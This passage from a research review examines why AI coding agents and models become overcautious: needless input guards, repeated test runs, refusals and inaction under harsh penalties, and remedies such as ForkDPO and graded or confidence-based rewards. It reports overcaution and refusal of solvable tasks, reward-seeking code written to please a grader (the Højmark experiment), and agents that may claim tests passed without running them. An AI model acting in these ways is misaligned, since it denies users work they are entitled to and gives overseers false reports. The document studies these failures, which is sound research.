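Hidden tests often try unusual inputs, such as an empty list or a negative number. Guards against these inputs are needed to pass, so training would teach the model to write them. The overcaution would appear later, when the model guards against an empty list in a program that never produces one. In this account, the reward does push towards caution. Penalizing excess code is one remedy, and another is to include training tasks in which the unusual input can't occur.

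The evidence suggests that training on test results encourages unnecessary rewriting only modestly. Hora and Fraser found that most methods in ordinary Python projects never raise an exception under test. The overcautious runs that Luo and colleagues collected from a small model passed about as often as the others, and larger edits gave Zhan and colleagues' starting models no advantage. But tests for programming puzzles cover edge cases much more heavily than tests for ordinary projects do, and none of these studies separately examines guards for unusual inputs.

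Studies have found that models' code often lacks boundary checks it needs, which also counts against a strong version of this explanation. If hidden tests had taught models to handle edge cases well, these omissions should be rare.

### A bug in every training task

Every program in Zhan and colleagues' main training set contains a bug, so training on it never rewards a model for concluding that the code is correct. After test-only training, the 9B model's reasoning contained the argument that there must be a bug because the prompt mentions one more than twice as often as before. This argument became slightly rarer in the 4B model's reasoning.

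Changing the wording of the request had about three times as much effect as the training did. When Zhan and colleagues told the models to check for a bug first and return the code unchanged if they found none, the share of correct programs left untouched rose from 30.6% to 68.3% for the starting 4B model and from 19.3% to 51.4% for the trained one.

However, the clearer request widened the gap between trained and untrained models. At 9B, the starting model left 71.0% of correct programs untouched and the trained one 51.5%, a difference of almost 20 points, compared with 6 under the original wording. Test-only training seems to have made the models worse at leaving correct programs unchanged, even when the instructions allowed it.

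The researchers also tried adding 1,055 correct programs to the 5,274 buggy ones. The reward for the buggy programs still depended only on tests, while the reward for the correct ones also penalized changed lines. With this mix, the 4B model's average edit on new buggy programs was 3.8 lines instead of 13.8. This suggests that the choice of training tasks can matter as much as the reward for each one, but the penalty on correct programs may have taught the model to make smaller edits to buggy programs too.

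### Writing what the grader is supposed to like

A model might also write defensive code because it expects graders to like it, whether or not they do. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied how strongly such beliefs affect a model's code. They further trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader preferred `try` blocks that return a fallback, while users preferred code that fails at once. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy writes in the style its documents attribute to the grader, the model's beliefs about the grader's preferences affect its code more than its beliefs about users' preferences do.

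The experiment used four checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. It also included two harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across the three choices and 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints followed the grader more than earlier ones did.

The experiment suggests that if a model infers from a few training tasks that graders favor `try` blocks, it may add them even where they have never been rewarded. It doesn't show that real graders reward defensive code, because the documents were false.

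A side measurement by Højmark and colleagues is more relevant to the cause of overcaution. Before adding any documents, they counted how often each checkpoint, given short Python problems, chose `try` blocks over code that fails immediately. They report that the rate was "similarly close to the edge" of the scale at all four checkpoints, so it showed no sign of a large rise during the run. But the earliest checkpoint had already been through some reinforcement learning, and there is little to guard against in short problems. If the rate was near the top of the scale, it also had little room to rise.

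Kimi K2.5 hardly ever wrote `try` blocks in one of the coding tests, even after reading documents that said the grader favored them. The same was true of a version given extra reinforcement learning on tasks where it could cheat the tests. Rewarding a model for passing tests evidently doesn't always make it write `try` blocks.

### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

The most informative comparison would count the unnecessary guards one model writes after each stage of its training. If they were already common when the model had only imitated text, imitation would be the main source. A jump after the model learned from ratings would point to the raters, and a jump after it trained on tests would point to the reward or the choice of tasks. The *ParanoiaEval* pairs would work better for this than a count of edited lines, because they show whether each precaution is needed.

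Both Ke and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues trained copies of one model on the same tasks, with rewards that differed only in the penalty for excess code. Penalizing excess edits made the repairs much smaller. This is good evidence that a test-only reward fails to restrain over-editing, but it doesn't show that the reward caused it, because a penalty would also suppress over-editing that the model had learned from tutorials.

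To find out whether rewarding test results causes models to make larger edits, researchers would need a control group trained on random rewards unrelated to the tests. If edits grew as much in that group, the cause would be drift. Each version would need several training runs, because one run isn't enough to tell the reward's effect from drift.

Testing the edge-case explanation requires a separate comparison, in which two copies of a model train on the same tasks with the same pass/fail reward, but only one copy's tests include unusual inputs. If that copy then added more guards than the other to programs where such inputs can't occur, the tests would have taught it a useful habit that it applied too widely.

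## Why do needless checks survive training, and what removes them?

Suppose a user asks an agent to run one test file and report whether it passes. The agent runs the file, and all five tests pass in 0.74 seconds. It could now report the result, rerun the file, or run every test in the project. None of these changes the code, so the task succeeds whichever the agent picks. In an example from Luo and colleagues, a small model reran the file, got the same five passes, and only then reported them.

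Repeating a check leaves the outcome the same, so a reward based only on the code can't discourage it. Such a reward can't discourage skipped checks either, because an agent that claims a test passed without running it also leaves the code unchanged.

To study these choices, Luo and colleagues built 368 tasks from 34 open-source Python and Go projects. In most, the agent must run a test once, run it a few times to see whether it is stable, or add an entry to a list and test the change. Each task has one version that states how much checking to do and another that usually leaves it open. The success test inspects only the project's files, and a separate set of rules labels needless checks. Any check beyond a stated limit counts as needless. When the request states no limit, the rules allow one extra test run but count running the whole test suite as needless.

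The small model was Qwen3.5-4B, whose overcautious runs passed about as often as its other runs but took longer.

### How often stronger models check too much

Luo and colleagues also ran four frontier models on 48 tasks from projects they had kept out of training.

| Model | Runs with excess, limit stated | Runs with excess, no limit stated | Whole-suite runs, no limit stated | Other excess, no limit stated |
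|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.6% | 64.0% | 49.7% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.7% | 78.5% | 52.9% | 25.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.4% | 82.6% | 51.1% | 31.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21.4% | 97.9% | 54.7% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 6.8% | 70.3% | 53.6% | 16.7% |

A stated limit prevents most of the excess, as it did in *ParanoiaEval*.

The rates without a limit depend heavily on the rule about whole suites. The open version of 26 of the 48 tasks (54%) includes the request to "see whether the tests pass now" and doesn't name a test. Every model ran the whole suite in about 54% of its runs, so the models probably took the request literally. In one training task with this wording, the small model ran the whole suite in 284 seconds and got 1,426 passes and four errors. The errors may have come from the test environment, but a user who asks whether the tests pass would probably want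 to know about them. An agent that ran a single passing file would have satisfied the rules and reported no problem.

It is also debatable whether some of the other extra checks were needless. One request was to run a test "a few times" and report whether it was stable. In three of four samples, Opus 5.5 ran the test ten more times after it had passed three times. A test that fails at random 10% of the time has a 73% chance of passing three times in a row, but only a 25% chance of passing 13 times in a row. The extra runs therefore gave the user better evidence, and they took little time because the test was fast.

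Luo and colleagues placed the frontier models at steps where the small model had gone on to run a whole test suite. They report that 81% to 91% of the frontier models' "decisive" actions were excessive. This figure excludes reading files and other preparation, which is what the models did most often. Of all actions sampled at these steps, 22% to 41% were excessive.

### Why an outcome reward gives no reason to stop

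The proof that an outcome reward has no effect at a silent fork is short. Let $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ takes action $a$ at step $s$, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the average reward that follows. Training changes the parameters in the direction that raises the average reward, and the contribution from this step is

$$\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a).$$

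Each term multiplies the change in an action's probability by that action's average reward. At a silent fork, every action has the same average reward, $c$, so $c$ can move outside the sum:

$$c \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0.$$

The probabilities of an agent's possible actions always add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount. If all the actions earn the same reward, this shift doesn't change the expected reward.

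For example, suppose an agent submits half the time, reruns the test 30% of the time and runs the whole suite 20% of the time, and succeeds 95% of the time in each case. The average reward is 0.95 for each action and for the step as a whole, so every action has an advantage of zero.

The proof is about averages at one step. In a small batch, the runs with a needless check may pass more often by chance, and training will then reinforce the check. Training at other steps also changes the same parameters, so a habit rewarded there can spread to a silent fork. Luo and colleagues didn't measure how much either effect matters, because none of the training runs they compared used an outcome reward alone.

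Other experiments show that agents often do more work as they train on outcomes. In *MCP-Universe RL* (2026), a bug-fixing agent's success rate rose from about 0.11 to 0.43 under a pass/fail reward, while its average response grew from 13,000 to 33,000 tokens. It had learned to investigate more before editing, which may well have helped. In *Doing More with Less Tokens*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train three Qwen3.5 models on 640 programming tasks. After training, the largest model used 5.2 million tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified, up from 2.9 million, but solved only two percentage points more of the tasks. The smallest, the same 4B model that Luo and colleagues used, went from 4.5 million to 6.8 million tokens per task and solved 4.6 points more.

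Neither experiment counted needless checks. But if extra work increases reward on hard tasks, an agent may learn to do it on easy ones as well. In that case the reward would encourage caution, though not at the silent forks.

Extreme overchecking can also make an agent fail the task, and an outcome reward does discourage runs that fail this way. In some runs, the small model executed a whole test suite between two and seventeen times. In most of those that failed, it then wrote a configuration file into a project that the task required it to leave unchanged. In others, it ran out of time or steps.

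### Penalizing the whole run

An obvious remedy is to reward a run only if it succeeds and contains no needless check. Luo and colleagues show why this reward can leave little to learn from. If a run has $m$ silent forks and the agent shows restraint at fork $i$ with probability $p_i$, the chance of a clean run is

$$\rho = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_m.$$

With ten forks and a 70% chance of restraint at each, $\rho$ is $0.7^{10}$, or 2.8%. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward, which for $G$ successful attempts happens with probability

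$$\rho^G + (1-\rho)^G.$$

When each group has six attempts, 84% of groups are useless, nearly always because no attempt was clean. If runs had only two forks, 49% of them would be clean and only 3% of groups would be useless, so the problem is worst in long runs.

Luo and colleagues tried this reward on the 4B model. On tasks with no stated limit, every attempt got the same reward in 71% of groups, and no attempt earned anything in 56%. (The 74% in their abstract also includes tasks with a stated limit, where most groups had identical rewards because every attempt was clean.) No attempt earned a reward in 26% of groups whose typical run had four commands or fewer, compared with 74% of groups whose typical run had five to eight. After 12 rounds and 6,883 runs, the share of test runs with excess had risen from 59.4% to 64.6%, a change that could easily be chance.

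This reward also doesn't distinguish good choices from bad ones within a run. A run with nine restrained choices and one needless rerun earns zero, the same as a run with ten needless reruns. If another attempt in the group was clean, training discourages all ten choices in the first run, including the nine good ones.

These results are evidence against an all-or-nothing penalty, but not against every penalty applied to a whole run. Suppose six successful attempts contain one, one, two, two, three and three needless checks. All six would earn zero under the all-or-nothing reward. Deducting 0.1 from a reward of 1 for each needless check would instead give them between 0.7 and 0.9, and training would favour the attempts with the fewest needless checks.

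Li and colleagues use a graded scheme of this kind, although it counts tokens instead of checks. They compare each attempt's token use with the median among attempts that had the same outcome, and give less credit to those above it. The comparison applies only when more than 60% of the attempts in a group solve the task, and a cap keeps training from discouraging successful attempts or encouraging failed ones. They also penalize the steps where the model's next-word predictions were most confident, because repeated commands and excessive exploration were more common in those steps.

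With this reward, the 4B model used 4.5 million tokens per task, the same as before training, and solved 40.0% of tasks, compared with 37.4% under GRPO. The largest model used 2.7 million tokens, compared with 5.2 million under GRPO, and solved slightly more tasks. The comparison tests both penalties together, and the agents may have cut useful reading as well as needless checks. But it shows that training can reduce an agent's work without lowering its success rate.

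*FrogNano* (2026) describes another 4B coding agent trained with a graded penalty. A successful run earns 1 if the model writes at most $N$ tokens. A longer run of $n$ tokens earns

$$1 - \alpha \ln(n/N),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Failed runs earn zero whatever their length, so the agent isn't penalized further for exploring a problem it can't solve. However, the training discards any group in which every attempt has the same test result before it applies the penalty. If the agent solves a task every time, the penalty never affects that task, even though needless work may be the only thing left to improve.

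*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that, in mathematics, models rewarded only for correct answers called external tools more and more as training went on. A reward that also counted tool calls reduced them by 66.7% for a 7B model and 60.7% for a 32B model, with no loss of accuracy.

### Training on the step where the excess begins

Luo and colleagues' own remedy, ForkDPO, teaches the model at the step where it first goes too far. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of responses, one better and one worse. The procedure is:

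1. Run the untrained model on the training tasks and keep the successful runs.
2. Replay each run with the rules and find the first excessive action.
3. Return to the point just before that action and sample 12 alternatives from the same model.
4. Take the first alternative that submits finished work or runs a check the task still needs. If there is none, borrow a submission from a restrained run of the same task.
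5. Train the model to prefer this action to the excessive one.

The two actions in a pair follow exactly the same history, so the model isn't rewarded or blamed for anything else in the run. For a preferred action $a^+$ and a rejected action $a^-$, the loss is

$$\log\!\left(1 + e^{\,h(a^-) - h(a^+)}\right), \qquad h(a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the untrained model, and $h$ measures how much more likely an action has become since training began. The loss falls as the preferred action becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

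Another set of pairs starts just before the agent runs a required test. The preferred action is to run the test, and the rejected one is to submit without it. The final mixture had 317 pairs that discourage excess checks and 190 that discourage skipping required ones. As a control, the researchers moved the pairs that discourage excess checks to random steps of the same runs.

| Test result | Untrained | DPO at random steps | ForkDPO |
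|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with excess, no limit stated | 70.3% | 67.7% | 58.9% |
| Whole-suite runs, no limit stated | 53.6% | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Other excess, no limit stated | 16.7% | 14.6% | 6.3% |
| Runs with excess, limit stated | 6.8% | 6.0% | 5.7% |
| Submitted without the required check, limit stated | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Median time, no limit stated | 143 s | 128 s | 90 s |

ForkDPO removed more than half of the excess that didn't involve running a whole test suite, and runs became much shorter. Training took under an hour, although collecting the examples took 158 hours of agent time. The control had much less effect, probably because the first excessive action comes early, after a median of two actions, and a randomly chosen step rarely falls on it.

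Whole-suite runs hardly changed, even though 136 of the 317 pairs against excess were about them. Putting the training signal at the right step was therefore not enough. The model may have kept running whole suites because so many requests asked about "the tests", and a few hundred pairs couldn't override the plain meaning of that phrase.

The size of ForkDPO's effect is also uncertain because two measurements of the untrained model disagree. The untrained model showed excess in 70.3% of runs in the comparison with ForkDPO, but in 59.4% at the start of the GRPO experiment, which used half as many test runs. The lower figure is almost the same as ForkDPO's result. For excess other than whole-suite runs, the two measurements were 16.7% and 5.2%, a large gap to attribute to chance. In ForkDPO's favour, the control used the same number of test runs as ForkDPO and stayed at 67.7%, and ForkDPO's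 median time was well below the untrained model's in both measurements.

The pairs also taught little beyond the behaviours they covered. No pair covered edits outside the request, and the number of runs with such edits rose from 7 to 14 out of 384 on tasks with a stated limit.

### Training only against excess

Training an agent to avoid needless checks can also make it skip necessary ones. In an earlier, smaller experiment, Luo and colleagues trained one copy of the model only on preference pairs that discouraged needless checks. On one set of test tasks, it submitted without the required check in 11.9% of runs. On the tasks the pairs came from, completion fell from 99% to 70%. The preferred action in these pairs is often to submit, so the model may have learned to submit sooner whether or not it had finished.

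A second copy was also trained on pairs that discouraged skipping checks. None of its runs consisted only of a submission, and completion returned to 99%, but it kept only about a third of the reduction in runs with excess. On the same tasks, the share of runs with excess was 29.2% before training, 6.2% after one-sided training and 21.9% after this balanced training.

The one-sided copy also trained for three passes instead of two, at twice the learning rate, so the missing pairs may not explain the whole difference. Balance also didn't eliminate carelessness in the main experiment, where 1.6% of ForkDPO's runs submitted without doing a check named in the request. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty on tool calls early in training may similarly teach a model to avoid tools instead of recognizing when they help.

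### How much checking does a real task need?

Luo and colleagues could use fixed rules to label excessive checking because their tasks were simple enough that the request and the project determined how much checking was proportionate. In ordinary bug fixing, nobody can say in advance how many tests are enough. The rules' labels closely matched those of two annotators from the research team, but in a small audit of ForkDPO's runs, 4 of the 19 runs marked as excessive were fine. The researchers trained one small model, which had only a command line.

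In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 wrote new test files in 2.4% of its attempts at SWE-bench Verified and solved 71.8% of the tasks, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6% of its attempts and solved 63.4%. These models differ in many ways, so the researchers also changed four models' instructions to encourage or discourage new test files. The number of tasks each model solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The amount of computing changed substantially for three of the four.

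If writing tests has so little effect on success, an outcome reward would do little to strengthen or weaken the habit. But a difference of 13 tasks in 500, or 2.6 percentage points, would be large enough to influence training if it were real.

Tests also have purposes other than passing the benchmark. Chen and colleagues found that agents' test files contained more statements that print values than statements that check them, so agents often use tests to learn how a program behaves. Tests can also protect the project later, and those that Goel and colleagues studied caught some planted bugs that the benchmark's tests missed. A trainer who penalized every test that didn't affect the benchmark result would discourage these useful tests too.

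### Reruns that have nothing to do with caution

Agents also repeat tests because something has gone wrong. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,200 runs from Claude Code and a simpler program, Mini-SWE-Agent. It counted a test as repeated if the agent ran it again without changing its patch. Agents repeated tests in 50% to 83% of tasks, depending on the agent and model, and the repeats accounted for up to 5.4% of a task's cost.

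They identify three common causes. Sometimes the agent doesn't know how to run a project's tests. In one Django task, Claude Code tried the wrong command eight times before it found the project's own test program. Sometimes the output is cut off or unclear, so the agent reruns the test to find out what failed. And sometimes the agent is stuck. In another Django task, an agent knew it should either update an outdated test or redesign its fix, but couldn't choose between them. It ran one group of tests 22 times and another test 18 times before it reached its step limit and failed.

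Penalizing reruns would be a poor remedy for the first two causes, because the agent would still need the information. Clearer test output and a note on how to run the tests would address them more directly. Luo and colleagues' rules allow for this by ignoring test commands that fail to start.

Hu and colleagues also gave the agents seven general written principles, including one to rerun tests only when the code has changed or new evidence justifies it. The principles cut the average cost of a task by 8% to 42% in six of eight settings, with little change in success. Reruns fell by 39% for Mini-SWE-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, but by only 5% for Claude Code, and on a harder benchmark Claude Code's reruns rose by 46%. These counts vary a lot from run to run, so the rise may be due to chance.

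Claude Code did no better with rules that a model had written from its past runs. One rule was to run each test command "once per code state", but reruns rose by 13% on one benchmark and 25% on the other. The limits in Luo and colleagues' tasks worked much better, perhaps because each specified the exact test and the number of runs. A user can write such a limit for a simple request, but often can't for a bug that nobody has found yet.

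## What happens when the penalty for being wrong is raised?

A harsher penalty for failing can change the best behaviour when the model has a safe third option, but not when every attempt must pass or fail. In question answering, that option is to abstain, usually by writing "I don't know". A coding agent can abstain by asking the user a question, declining the task or leaving the code unchanged.

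Nearly all the experiments that vary the penalty use puzzles, mathematics problems, or factual and medical questions. They show how a penalty affects a model's willingness to attempt a task, so they are relevant to needless questions and refusals. They are much less relevant to needless guards and reruns, which an agent adds to an attempt rather than substituting for one. Even questions and refusals in coding differ from the abstentions in these experiments. A question to the user can bring information that improves the next attempt, while answering "I don't know" ends the task. Leaving the code unchanged is also the correct response when there is no bug to fix.

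### How sure a model should be before it answers

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses $\lambda$ and abstaining earns 0. If the model has a probability $q$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$q - \lambda(1-q) = (1+\lambda)\,q - \lambda.$$

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when

$$q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Answer only if the chance of being right is above | Average score for answering when 90% sure |
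|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 83.3% | 0.4 |
| 20 | 95.2% | −1.1 |

The right $\lambda$ is the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. If a correct patch saves a developer one hour and a wrong one wastes five, $\lambda$ should be 5. An agent trained with $\lambda = 20$ would decline tasks it had a 90% chance of getting right, and the developer would lose an average of 0.4 hours on each of those tasks.

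### Training with larger penalties

*Honesty over Accuracy*, first posted in November 2025, calls training with this reward "Reinforced Hesitation". In one experiment, the researchers trained five copies of Qwen3.5-4B, each with a different penalty, on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Right, when it answered |
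|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.48% | 0.08% | 11.44% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.61% | 6.13% | 6.25% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.78% | 8.16% | 6.05% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.81% | 12.96% | 5.23% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.85% | 34.39% | 2.75% | 95.8% |

A small penalty of $\lambda = 1$ reduced wrong answers by five percentage points and right answers by less than one. Raising $\lambda$ from 5 to 10 reduced wrong answers by only 2.5 points but right answers by 19, so the model lost almost eight right answers for each wrong one it avoided.

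That is still worth it if a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good. The $\lambda = 10$ copy then scores 0.35 per problem, and the $\lambda = 5$ copy scores 0.30. But if a wrong answer does only five times as much harm as a right one does good, the $\lambda = 10$ copy is overcautious and scores 0.49, compared with 0.56 for the $\lambda = 5$ copy.

The researchers also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles about an island where some people always tell the truth and the rest always lie. Without a penalty, it almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties between 1 and 5, it got under 2% wrong but abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones.

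Larger penalties were riskier. With $\lambda = 10$, the model was abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles after 80 training steps, though this fell to 10% by step 300. With $\lambda = 20$, training ended in universal abstention. (A figure caption in the same paper describes only a lower rate of answering, so the collapse may not have been total.)

Abstaining on every puzzle scores zero, while the $\lambda = 10$ model earned 0.56 per puzzle when the researchers scored it with a penalty of 20. The $\lambda = 20$ model was therefore too cautious even under the reward it was trained on.

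A second penalty may have contributed. The model also lost half of $\lambda$ for any response that was malformed or longer than 4,096 tokens. At the start, about 90% of its responses to hard puzzles and 25% of those to easy ones hit that limit. With $\lambda = 20$, each of these responses lost ten points, which the model could avoid with a quick "I don't know".

### Penalties that appear only in the prompt

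The same researchers told 11 leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 1 to 100. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model abstained at any penalty, although the models got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. At a penalty of 100, even a model that is wrong 6% of the time averages about −5 per question, while a model that never answers scores zero.

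In one arithmetic problem with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 identified the question as ambiguous and wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply, but then gave a wrong answer. Penalties affected the models more on graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% without a penalty to 20.8% with a penalty of 100. All 11 models are now old, and newer ones may respond better to penalties.

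Training a single model to follow whatever penalty the prompt states is harder than training one model per penalty. When the researchers tried it on MATH, the abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points between the separately trained copies.

He, He and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. The user states a target accuracy $p$, and a wrong answer is penalized by $p/(1-p)$, which makes $p$ the confidence threshold for answering. They dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation and gradually shrank the rewards for high targets during training. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%. The model still answered too often at the 90%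 target.

They blame earlier failures partly on that division, but it can't explain the weak response in *Honesty over Accuracy*, whose training method already left it out.

The *ParanoiaEval* runs showed that coding agents respond much better to a stated limit on checking. The limit specifies an action, so the agent doesn't have to estimate its chance of being wrong.

### Why a model can stop answering questions it can solve

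Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how training can produce far more abstention than the reward calls for. Suppose $\lambda$ is 4.5, so that the threshold is 82%. The model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 20% chance on the rest. Answering an easy question earns 0.45 on average, and answering a hard one loses 3.4. The best policy is to answer only the easy ones, but training can miss it:

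1. At the start, the model answers 88% of the questions, easy and hard alike, and loses about 1.3 points per question.
2. The quickest way to cut the loss is to become less willing to answer anything. The same parameters control this willingness for all questions, so it falls on the easy ones too.
3. Soon the model answers so rarely that it gets almost no evidence that the easy questions were worth answering. The training signal is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is now the probability of answering. This is 0.25 when $p$ is one half and about 0.001 when $p$ is one in a thousand.
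4. Meanwhile, the average reward climbs from −1.3 towards zero, so anyone watching the reward would think that training was going well.

A KL penalty ought to pull the model back towards its starting point. But the strength of its pull contains the same factor. If $v$ is the log-odds of answering and $v_0$ its starting value, then

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{KL}}{dv} = p(1-p)\,(v - v_0).$$

As $p$ approaches zero, the pull weakens along with the reward signal. The KL penalty for refusing everything is also small. For a model that initially answers each question with probability 88%, total refusal has a KL of $\ln(1/0.12)$, or about 2.1. With a typical penalty strength of 0.01, that deducts 0.02 points, while refusing saves 1.3 points. Che and colleagues note that measuring the KL in the opposite direction would keep the model answering at least occasionally, because that penalty grows without limit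 as refusal becomes certain.

The collapse happens only if answering everything loses points on average, a limited set of parameters shared across questions controls whether the model answers, and the model can abstain during training. With $\lambda = 1$, answering everything in the example gains an average of 0.1 points per question, so the collapse never starts.

Che and colleagues tested this on trivia questions with Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a training method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. On 500 held-out questions that the model was good at, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. The median stayed at 1.000 in a control that removed the reward signal from only the hard questions. All three repetitions of each version gave the same result, so the hard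 questions caused the refusals on the easy ones.

A 7B model also collapsed within ten steps, but recovered after more than 6,000 steps. This was a single run, and few people would keep training for that long.

The experiment made collapse easy because Che and colleagues chose a mixture of questions on which answering everything gives a net loss, and because each model had to choose between answering and refusing with its first token. They didn't test refusals in free text, and both models come from one family.

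The *Honesty over Accuracy* results fit the first condition only loosely. A model trained without a penalty solved about 84% of the logic puzzles. That is above the threshold for $\lambda = 5$ but below the thresholds for 10 and 20, the two penalties at which the mass refusals appeared. On MATH, the threshold for $\lambda = 10$ was also slightly above the accuracy of a model that always answers, but the model trained with that penalty still answered two thirds of the problems.

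A coding agent could face the same conditions if most of its training tasks were too hard for it and it lost several points for each failed patch. It might then learn to decline easy tasks as well.

### How group scoring can cancel the penalty

Standard GRPO adds a different problem because its normalization can cancel the size of the penalty, even when the model is allowed to abstain. Suppose a model abstains in seven of eight attempts and gives a wrong answer in the eighth. The wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65 whether $\lambda$ is 1 or 20. If that answer is right instead, it gets +2.65. Training therefore encourages answering whenever the model is right more than half the time, as if $\lambda$ were 1.

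Under a designed penalty of 20, a model that is 60% sure loses 7.4 points on average by answering, but in groups like these GRPO would still push it to answer. The designed penalty has an influence only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together. He et al. found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

When answers are more common, the penalty instead pushes the model toward refusing questions where its chance of being right is between 50% and the designed threshold. Che and colleagues predict that the model will settle into answering these questions roughly once per group of attempts, so the group size would determine how cautious it is. A trainer who raises the penalty under standard GRPO may therefore get either mass refusal or almost no extra caution.

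### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

Che and colleagues' remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and also report a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. The score is

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2,$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier rule. It is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that a model earns the most on average by reporting its true chance of being right. The user applies the threshold $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ afterwards and discards any answer whose reported confidence is too low.

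The reward includes the $\alpha Y$ term because the Brier rule alone can give a less accurate model a higher score. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence averages 0.79. If its accuracy and reported confidence both fell to 10%, it would average 0.91. With $\alpha = 2$, the value used in the experiments, the averages become 1.39 and 1.11, so the more accurate model scores higher. Any $\alpha$ above 1 ensures this.

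With this reward, the 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it answered after the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. The 7B model reached 94% accuracy and answered 98%. In these runs, a small separate component read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the experiments don't show that a model would state it equally well in words.

Developers could train a coding agent the same way. The agent would always write a patch and report the chance that the patch passes the hidden tests. The user could then set the minimum chance they would accept for each project, such as a low one for a throwaway script and a high one for a payment system. This should reduce needless refusals, but it wouldn't help with flaws the tests don't catch, because an agent might rightly be 95% sure that a patch with a silent fallback will pass.

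*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps abstention as an action but discourages it on easy questions. It adds $1 - 2\hat p$ to the advantage of every attempt that abstained, where $\hat p$ is the fraction of answers in the group that are right. This adjustment is −0.67 when five of six answers are right and +0.67 when only one is. The paper's main measure rewards a model for declining questions it should decline and penalizes it for declining others. On that measure, the method beat a fixed reward of 1, 0 and −1 on only 17 of 31 sets of questions, and each result comes from one training run. The adjustment also needs at least one attempt that answers, so it can't help a model that has stopped answering.

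### Agents that learn to do nothing

Agents that take many steps can avoid penalties more simply, by stopping acting altogether. Li and Shi (2026) call this the "inaction trap" in *RLVP*. They trained a 30B model to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. One version of the reward penalized every step that produced an error and gave nothing for finishing a proof. Success fell to nearly zero in all three runs, because a model that attempts nothing makes no errors. Training an airline customer-service agent with generic rules, such as confirming before acting, also led to inaction within a few rounds.

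Their closest test to coding, TerminalBench, went better. Agents there complete tasks by typing shell commands, and they rewarded a 4B model for success and penalized destructive commands, such as deleting a whole directory. Compared with rewarding success alone, this cut destructive commands from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt, while productive commands rose from about 4 to 13. Success was 10% with the penalty and 12% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. Because success rates were so low, it is unclear whether the penalty would make a more capable agent too cautious.

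Li and Shi advise trainers to penalize specific bad actions instead of a lack of progress, and to keep success as the agent's main reason to act. They also recommend pairing each penalty with credit for the proper action, but this credit can itself create overcaution. In a bug-fixing experiment with an 8B model, they gave credit for running tests and making edits, and penalized edits without tests. By the end of the two training runs, the agent ran tests an average of 7.6 and 12.9 times per attempt, a four- to tenfold increase, but fixed essentially no bugs. Li and Shi see the increase as better engineering discipline, but the reward could equally have taught the agent to test too much, because each test run earned credit whether or not it was useful.

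Robots trained under strict safety limits can stop moving altogether. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, trained a simulated robot hand to turn a pen without dropping it. As they lowered the permitted rate of drops, the hand dropped the pen less often but became worse at turning it. At a limit of one drop per 100 attempts, it didn't move. They think the heavy penalties came too early, before the hand had learned that it could turn the pen safely.

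In a simpler test, an agent had to cross an island to a goal without stepping into water. It ended up going back and forth between two or three squares near the start. When Mani and colleagues let it observe its distance from the nearest water, it learned to reach the goal. The agent had been treating every square as dangerous because it couldn't tell which ones were.

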